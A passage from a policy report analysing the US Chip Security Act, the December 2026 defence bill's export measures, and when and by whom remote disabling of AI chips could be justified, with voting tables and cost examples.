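The June text would not necessarily add anything to chips. Its examples of a "chip security mechanism" include on-site audits, signed assurances from a reliable American company, and location checks based on how long a chip takes to reply. The Commerce Department could vary the requirement by region and by company.

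The June version also leaves more to the Secretary's judgement than the committee's March version did. Under the March version, Commerce had to impose the first requirement "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June version, it has to do so only as far as the Secretary's own recommendations to Congress allow. The Secretary can waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions are met.

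Combining the mechanisms would provide some defence in depth, because an auditor who visits the approved data centre will find a chip missing even if a smuggler has faked its location. But Commerce could accept audits alone, and the text calls only for "periodic" ones. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, since the detection rates worked out earlier for inspections assume that the owner cannot predict which chips will be chosen.

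Both versions of the bill would also have Commerce estimate what it would cost to defeat, on a large scale, the methods it studies. These estimates could be one of the bill's most useful results, because the attack costs in earlier sections of this report were only illustrative.

### Does the bill ban kill switches?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the bill's critics, says that the Act "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. As evidence, the reply quotes a phrase from an earlier draft of the bill that also appears in the June text.

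The phrase comes from a rule of construction, a clause that tells courts and officials how to read the rest of a law. It begins: "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to". A list of six things follows. First on the list is requiring any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area.)

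This wording makes clear that Congress has not ordered Commerce to require kill switches, but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring them. The clause also does not apply to manufacturers, who could still build kill switches.

The clause matters most for the first requirement, which the Secretary must impose. Without it, someone might argue that reliable verification requires a chip that stops working when it leaves the approved country. The clause matters less for the later mechanisms, which the Secretary "may" require but does not have to.

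Supporters could reply that a government department has only the powers Congress gives it, and that the section as a whole is about detection. The changes since 2025 help their case, because the drafters removed the words "prevent" and "hinder" from the aims, along with the study of changing a chip's function. But they kept the study of "any other method" that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and shutting down a smuggled chip would do that. The most natural reading is that the section gives Commerce no clear power to require kill switches but does not prohibit them.

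The fifth item on the list further weakens the supporters' reading. It preserves the Secretary's existing enforcement powers under other laws, including the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce uses that Act to decide which exports need a licence, and it often attaches conditions to the licences it grants. If Commerce told NVIDIA that it would approve sales to a certain country only for chips that needed regular permission to run, it would be relying on the 2018 Act, so the rule of construction, which covers only the new section, would not apply. Nobody has tested whether the 2018 Act allows such a condition.

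A manufacturer might find it hard to get a court to decide the question. The June text adopts a provision of the 2018 Act that exempts Commerce's decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. The manufacturer could still argue that Commerce had acted unconstitutionally or entirely outside its powers, but such cases are harder to win. To ban kill switch requirements outright, Congress could write that the Secretary may not require a kill switch under this or any other law.

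### Which responses the wording leaves open

The words "hinder the capability or functionality" cover more than kill switches. Permanently disabling a chip, letting its licence expire or slowing it to 1% of its normal speed would all hinder it. On a literal reading, encrypting the traffic between accelerators might also count, because it uses some of their computing power.

Erasing a signing key when someone opens the chip's enclosure would probably be acceptable if the chip can run without the key. The chip would keep computing but could no longer prove where it was. Under the June text, Commerce could require companies to report such a failure once they have had reasonable time to investigate or repair it. This is close to the policy of relying on tamper evidence and inspection.

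Under a second item on the list, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. This makes a strong enclosure less likely and favours checks that manufacturers can add through software or firmware, which are quicker to introduce but easier to defeat. In a March 2026 letter, the office of Senator Tom Cotton, the bill's sponsor in the Senate, accepted that "no tool is foolproof".

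Stronger mechanisms could follow, but not soon. If Congress passed the June wording at the end of 2026, tracking would have to begin by the end of 2027, and Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to finish its first study of improvements. Any requirement based on that study could come as late as the end of 2030.

### The industry's objections to tracking

The main industry groups oppose the bill even though it asks for much less than a kill switch. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips. CCIA and other technology trade associations urged lawmakers to evaluate the options with NIST, the US standards agency, before creating any new legal requirement.

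The June text partly meets this request. It begins with an assessment of costs and feasibility, in consultation with industry, and gives Commerce 210 days to report to Congress. The Action Fund regards calls for further study as a delaying tactic. It says the associations want proof that the technology works at a global scale but oppose the deployment that could provide that proof.

The objection about trust is harder to answer with a study. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but warns that a government mandate would look like deeper US control over American AI technology. The H20 dispute supports that warning, because the Chinese regulator treated calls for tracking as grounds for suspecting remote shutdown as well.

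The Action Fund replies that location checks, unlike the Clipper chip, need no new hardware, cannot read the owner's data, and would be run openly by companies. A chip that moved to another country would keep working as before. These are good answers to the charge that the bill repeats Clipper, but they may not reassure a foreign government that expects tracking to lead to disablement, especially as the 2025 bill included plans to study disablement.

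The industry is also divided. According to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, six companies wrote to congressional leaders in favour of the bill. They argued that better verification would bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets. The Action Fund similarly argues that without tracking, the government must choose between blocking sales to countries with a smuggling problem and letting the smuggling continue. It puts the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 at about 140,000, worth $5–7 billion.

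NVIDIA seems to have been more confident in private than its trade association was in public that tracking is feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had said of the anti-smuggling measures, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, the representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, which is a reason for some caution about his account, but it is consistent with NVIDIA's development of Fleet Intelligence, the tracking tool described earlier. His account concerns only the feasibility of tracking and is not evidence that NVIDIA would accept a kill switch.

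### The December defence bill

The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of how much support chip tracking has.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed from the House and Senate versions of the bill. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. An article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), identifies the Chip Security Act as one of three export-control measures in the bill. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on it. The negotiators could change the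 June wording, so the rule of construction should be checked against the final law before anyone relies on it.

The other chip measures would mostly restrict access to chips before they reach a buyer. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the bill would ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. These licences would be legal permissions for a transaction, unlike an operating licence, which the chip itself checks. A cloud company can cut off remote access without a kill switch by closing the customer's account, and the chips can keep serving other customers.

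China also objects to these measures, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* in July, when lawmakers were moving to add all three to the defence bill.

Lawmakers may not keep tracking separate from disabling. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. If the check could stop an unlicensed chip from working, Congress would have to decide whether to require the kind of mechanism that the June text left out.

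## Whether anyone may rightly disable another's chips

A public authority can be justified in suspending someone else's chips if it follows published rules and the owner can appeal. Permanently disabling them is much harder to justify, because nobody can reverse it if the decision was wrong. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches for AI but have left unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

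The nearest recent example involved models rather than chips. In June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored them in stages, ending on 1 July.

### Five premises

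The best argument for a legitimate power to disable chips has five premises:

1. The use of the chips threatens grave harm to other people.
2. Milder measures would fail to prevent it.
3. The owner knew the terms and agreed to them.
4. The authority is accountable, and owners can appeal its decisions.
5. The loss falls mainly on the party at fault.

If all five hold, the authority may disable the chips. An extreme and immediate danger might justify disabling them without the owner's consent, just as firefighters may break into a burning house without asking. In less urgent cases, the argument depends heavily on consent.

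The first premise is problematic because the harm is usually a forecast. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, concede that misuse often depends on what people do with the results of a computation, and a chip cannot check that, so an authority would have to rely on a rough substitute, such as the size of a training run. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US court blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

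However, regulators cannot always wait for certainty. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. The grounding was provisional, and US regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 once airlines had made the required changes. Similar evidence could justify suspending a chip but not destroying it, because destruction cannot be undone.

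An opponent of the second premise can point out that inspections, fines and a halt to new supplies would deter most owners. That is a good reason to rule out disablement in most cases, but those measures cannot reach some owners, such as a smuggler whom nobody can find. Even then, the authority should choose the mildest response that works, so it needs more than one available. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's “Kill Switch” Fears*, describes the June order as a knee-jerk response to an alleged way around the models' safeguards, and says the government used export controls because it had no other tool. An authority that can slow a chip or suspend one customer's work has less reason to stop every customer's work.

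Consent is doubtful when few companies make leading accelerators, because a buyer who dislikes the terms may have no other supplier. A second-hand buyer may never have seen the terms, and an update may change them after the sale. A take-it-or-leave-it offer can still be fair if the terms are clear and cannot get worse. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet" that would allow the rules only to become more permissive, so buyers would know the strictest rules they could face when they paid. The drawback is that the authority could not add a restriction when a new danger appeared, or force owners to install a security fix.

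The June order shows how easily accountability can fail. Perez reports that the government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards, but disclosed no specific national-security finding and did not publish the order. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

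Better procedures are possible. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, a company could seek reconsideration of a shutdown order within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, though the order would stay in force during reconsideration. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Perez would also require each order to give reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, and state the conditions for resuming operation.

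An authority may still get around a successful appeal. When the court blocked the drilling ban, the government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this did not violate the injunction. The law should therefore bar an authority from reissuing a cancelled shutdown order without new evidence. Foreign owners have a further problem, because they would have to appeal to the courts of the government that stopped their chips.

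The fifth premise often fails because innocent people depend on the same chips. The drilling ban also had wide effects. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Supporters can reply that fines and sanctions also hurt employees and customers, and that the premise requires only that the loss fall *mainly* on the party at fault. This reply is fair if an AI company runs the chips for itself, but much weaker if a cloud provider rents them to thousands of customers and only one has broken the rules.

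### What a buyer state has to fear

A government that depends on imported chips has to consider whether the supplier state could disable those chips to stop its economy or its armed forces. A supplier can already refuse to sell more chips, but an embargo takes effect slowly. If chips last four years and the buyer has replaced them at a steady rate, an embargo removes about 2% of the fleet each month, and three-quarters are still working after a year. If the same chips need a seven-day operating licence from the supplier, the supplier can stop them all within a week by refusing to renew the licences.

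The danger is greatest for a country whose armed forces rely on AI. Aarne and Petrie note that whoever controls such a military's AI systems would in effect control the country. Ansari lists sovereignty among the main threats to governing AI through hardware.

This fear already affects European policy. Reiners reports that the EU joined a US-led alliance on AI supply chains in late June 2026, and that its senior digital official went to Washington to seek guaranteed access to American chips and models but returned with nothing. Reiners considers the fear of a kill switch overblown, because Washington can coerce its allies in less self-destructive ways than ordering its most profitable companies to cut off service.

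A deliberate shutdown may well be unlikely, but the ability to disable a buyer's chips gives the supplier leverage even if it is never used. A buyer negotiating over trade or defence would have to consider what might happen to its chips if it refused a demand. Similar worries affect arms sales. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from or reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, for reasons that include cost and concern about US control through the jet's software.

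Castro's objection that Americans would be outraged by such controls in foreign products rests on reciprocity, the principle that a state should not impose on others a power it would not accept over itself. Supporters might answer that unequal powers are sometimes fair. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets five states keep nuclear weapons while its other members promise not to acquire them. But those members agreed to this in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations, whereas a supplier that simply builds a switch into its exports has made no such bargain.

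Reversing the roles helps to show which powers are objectionable. The United States would not let China decide alone when to stop Chinese-made cranes in American ports, even if Chinese officials sincerely believed that a port was dangerous. It might accept a rule that it had helped to write, that applied equally to both countries and that neither could invoke alone. The objection from reciprocity is therefore strong against a power that one government can use at its discretion, but much weaker against a power that states share.

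Aarne and Petrie describe one fully reciprocal arrangement, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI hardware by withholding licences. This veto would be meant to give countries that are behind in AI some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology, though Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use it regularly. The arrangement could be dangerous in a crisis, when each bloc would have a reason to disable the others' chips before losing its own.

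A simpler remedy is for the buyer's own government to issue the licences for chips in its territory. The supplier then cannot disable the chips to harm the buyer's economy, and the buyer's government can still disable chips that criminals have obtained. But like any scheme that lets a state license its own chips, this one would not enforce a treaty against that state.

### One government, the manufacturer or several states

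Who should hold the power depends on whom it is meant to restrain.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main danger | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | Can act quickly, under review by its courts | May use the power to coerce other countries | Chips in its own territory |
| The manufacturer | Knows the hardware and has a contract with the buyer | May serve its own business interests or its home government | Carrying out decisions made by others |
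| Several states together | No state can disable chips alone | Deadlock, or a majority that targets one member | Treaties between states |

A manufacturer has some reason to stay neutral, since it would lose customers if it abused the power to disable chips. But it could still use that power to win a contract dispute or push customers into buying newer chips. It also could not protect foreign buyers from its home government. Anthropic disputed the June order but still complied. Perez points out that different parties can hold the authority to order a stop and the technical means to carry it out. A manufacturer could therefore run the licensing system while a public body decided who gets a licence.

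Joint control can protect against honest mistakes as well as self-interest. Suppose five states vote on each proposal to disable a group of chips. Each state supports an unjustified proposal 10% of the time and a justified one 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Votes needed | Unjustified proposals that pass | Justified proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.999% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 99.1% |
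| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59.0% |

Requiring all five votes nearly eliminates unjustified shutdowns, but it also blocks about two-fifths of justified ones. Requiring three votes would be a good compromise if the states judged each case independently, but allies often do not. If three of the five always follow the same leader, that leader's mistakes alone let 10% of unjustified proposals pass. Common-cause failure can therefore defeat a committee just as it defeats layers of hardware. Requiring a fourth vote, which would have to come from outside the alliance, lowers that 10% to 1.9%.

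### Preventing capture and deadlock

Aarne and Petrie propose several safeguards against abuse, in addition to the joint approval of rules and licences described earlier. States would commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security, and could write that limit into their laws or constitutions. The controls would apply only to specialised AI chips, not to people's phones or personal computers. Aarne and Petrie also compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights, though they consider the ruleset too difficult to build into early versions.

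These safeguards cannot fully prevent both capture and deadlock. A state that can veto every decision can block enforcement against itself, but without a veto, the other states can combine against it, for example by slowing a type of chip that it uses more than they do. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules, and suggest that smaller states could share one as a bloc. But each additional veto makes it harder to respond to a new danger, because the member most willing to take risks can block the response.

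The most promising compromise is to let states veto the rules but not their application. For instance, states could agree in advance that a chip loses its licence if its owner cannot produce it for inspection. A state could reject that rule at the start, but could not block its enforcement later if its own chips went missing. This works only if the rule depends on facts that inspectors or devices can establish. A ban on "dangerous research" would bring back the original problem, because somebody would have to decide what counts as dangerous.

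In *flexHEG*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, accepts that a governing authority may prevent some computations, but only under openly disclosed policies. The authority must have no "secret lever" for shutting down an owner's work. A quorum could change the quorum itself, so that one country could start the scheme and others could join later without new hardware. Updates could also permanently rule out certain future restrictions.

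Disclosure protects owners against a hidden switch but not against an unfair published policy. Davidad would also allow policies to change as often as every ten minutes, so that the system could respond to an AI emergency. Ten minutes' notice gives an owner little chance to challenge a new restriction. Emergency updates should therefore only suspend chips, and lapse within days unless the full quorum confirms them.

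The power to change the quorum needs a limit too, since members that can admit new states might also be able to expel existing ones. The founders could prevent this with a permanent restriction. Davidad would also let policies include some confidential data, such as material for security tests. If so, each state should have its own reviewers examine that data, because an undisclosed test that chips must pass could become a secret means of controlling them.

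### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

An authority can lift a wrongful suspension, but after a wrongful destruction it can only pay compensation. At the depreciation rate used earlier, suspending 10,000 new accelerators for a month costs their owner $6.25 million, while destroying them costs $300 million, 48 times as much. If one order in ten is mistaken, the loss to innocent owners, averaged over all orders, is $625,000 per order for month-long suspensions and $30 million for destruction. These figures exclude lost business, for which an owner may also need compensation after a suspension.

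Money may not be enough to replace the chips. The owner may face a long wait for new ones, or export controls may prevent their sale. In either case, an appeal against the destruction would determine who pays but would not restore the owner's work.

The risk that an owner will break the lock on a suspended chip may justify a destructive tamper response, but it does not justify letting an authority destroy intact chips by remote command, because those chips have already stopped if the licence system works.

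A tamper response leaves no time for a hearing first. A similar issue arises with industrial emergency shutdown systems, which halt refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026, *AI Kill Switches*). Nobody expects a hearing before a refinery shuts down, but its operator can normally restart it.

An automatic response can satisfy the requirement of notice if the seller clearly explains beforehand what will trigger it. It is fairest when the trigger is a plain physical fact, such as a hole in the enclosure, that the owner can avoid causing. The hearing has to take place after the response, and the owner needs evidence for it. A device that erases its data might also erase the sensor readings that would prove a false alarm, so it should regularly send those readings to an independent record outside the enclosure. The burden of proof should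 fall on the authority or the manufacturer, because an owner cannot easily show what happened inside a sealed device.

Whoever caused the error should pay for it: the manufacturer for a defective sensor, the authority for a mistaken order, and the owner for neglected maintenance. The key-holder should pay for damage done with a stolen key if poor security made the theft possible. A levy on chips could cover losses that nobody can explain. In the earlier example, 50 false triggers a year among 100,000 chips would cost $2 million, or $20 per chip a year. That levy could not cover a cooling failure that destroyed $800 million of chips at once, so it would need to be backed by insurance or a government guarantee. For chips abroad, the authority should deposit money with a neutral body in advance, since a foreign owner might otherwise be unable to collect.

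### Four cases

Stolen chips are the easiest case. The thief has no right to use them, and the rightful owner can ask the authority to stop renewing the chips' licences. Suspension is better than destruction because the police may recover the chips. The authority should ask for proof of theft, because a seller could otherwise falsely report chips as stolen during a dispute over payment. Anyone who bought the chips in good faith should also get a hearing.

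The argument from consent fails for an owner who bought chips lawfully before the rules changed. Suppose a compulsory firmware update makes 10,000 two-year-old accelerators depend on a licence, and the authority then refuses to issue one. The chips are worth about $15,000 each, so the owner loses about $150 million without breaking any rule. A grave danger could still justify stopping the chips, as it justified grounding aircraft that airlines had bought lawfully. But the whole public benefits from the new restriction, so the government should compensate the owner.

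Moving chips instead of disabling them might avoid most of the loss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that owners of small groups of chips move them, where necessary, into larger monitored data centres and keep using them remotely. The owners would lose physical possession but could still do permitted work.

The authority may be able to direct the loss at the party at fault even when a cluster also serves a hospital. Suppose one customer is using most of a 10,000-chip cluster for a forbidden training run, while the hospital uses 50 chips to analyse scans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that operators could unplug particular chips or servers and leave the rest of a data centre running, and that cameras or inspectors could confirm this. The authority could achieve the same result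 by suspending the other 9,950 chips while continuing to license the hospital's 50. At 40% of their capacity, 50 chips would need about 16 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the exception would carry little risk.

The authority would have to check that those 50 chips did only the hospital's work. Otherwise, cloud companies might host a hospital on every cluster to shield their other customers. If the authority could not separate the two workloads, it should give the hospital time to move, unless the danger was immediate. Perez also proposes legally requiring hospitals to maintain a minimum service, such as enough capacity to triage patients, when an AI system stops.

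Chips in a rival state during a war are the hardest case. The state's government may never have agreed to let anyone disable them, and it cannot expect its enemy to hear an appeal fairly. The justification would have to come from the laws of war, which permit attacks on military targets. If an army may lawfully bomb a data centre that guides missiles, disabling the data centre's chips remotely could achieve the same result without killing anyone. But withholding licences from a whole country would also stop the chips used by its hospitals, banks and power companies, and the laws of war forbid attacks directed at civilians.

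Military chips are also the least likely to have a working off switch. Aarne and Petrie leave open how to stop a state from replacing a controlled chip in a weapon with an unrestricted one when war breaks out. Disabling chips would therefore mainly affect civilian owners who had trusted the supplier, and it would confirm the fears of every other buyer. A state that can sign licences for its own chips has some protection against having them disabled. States without that right would need another guarantee, such as licences that renew automatically during a war unless a group of neutral states agrees to withdraw them.
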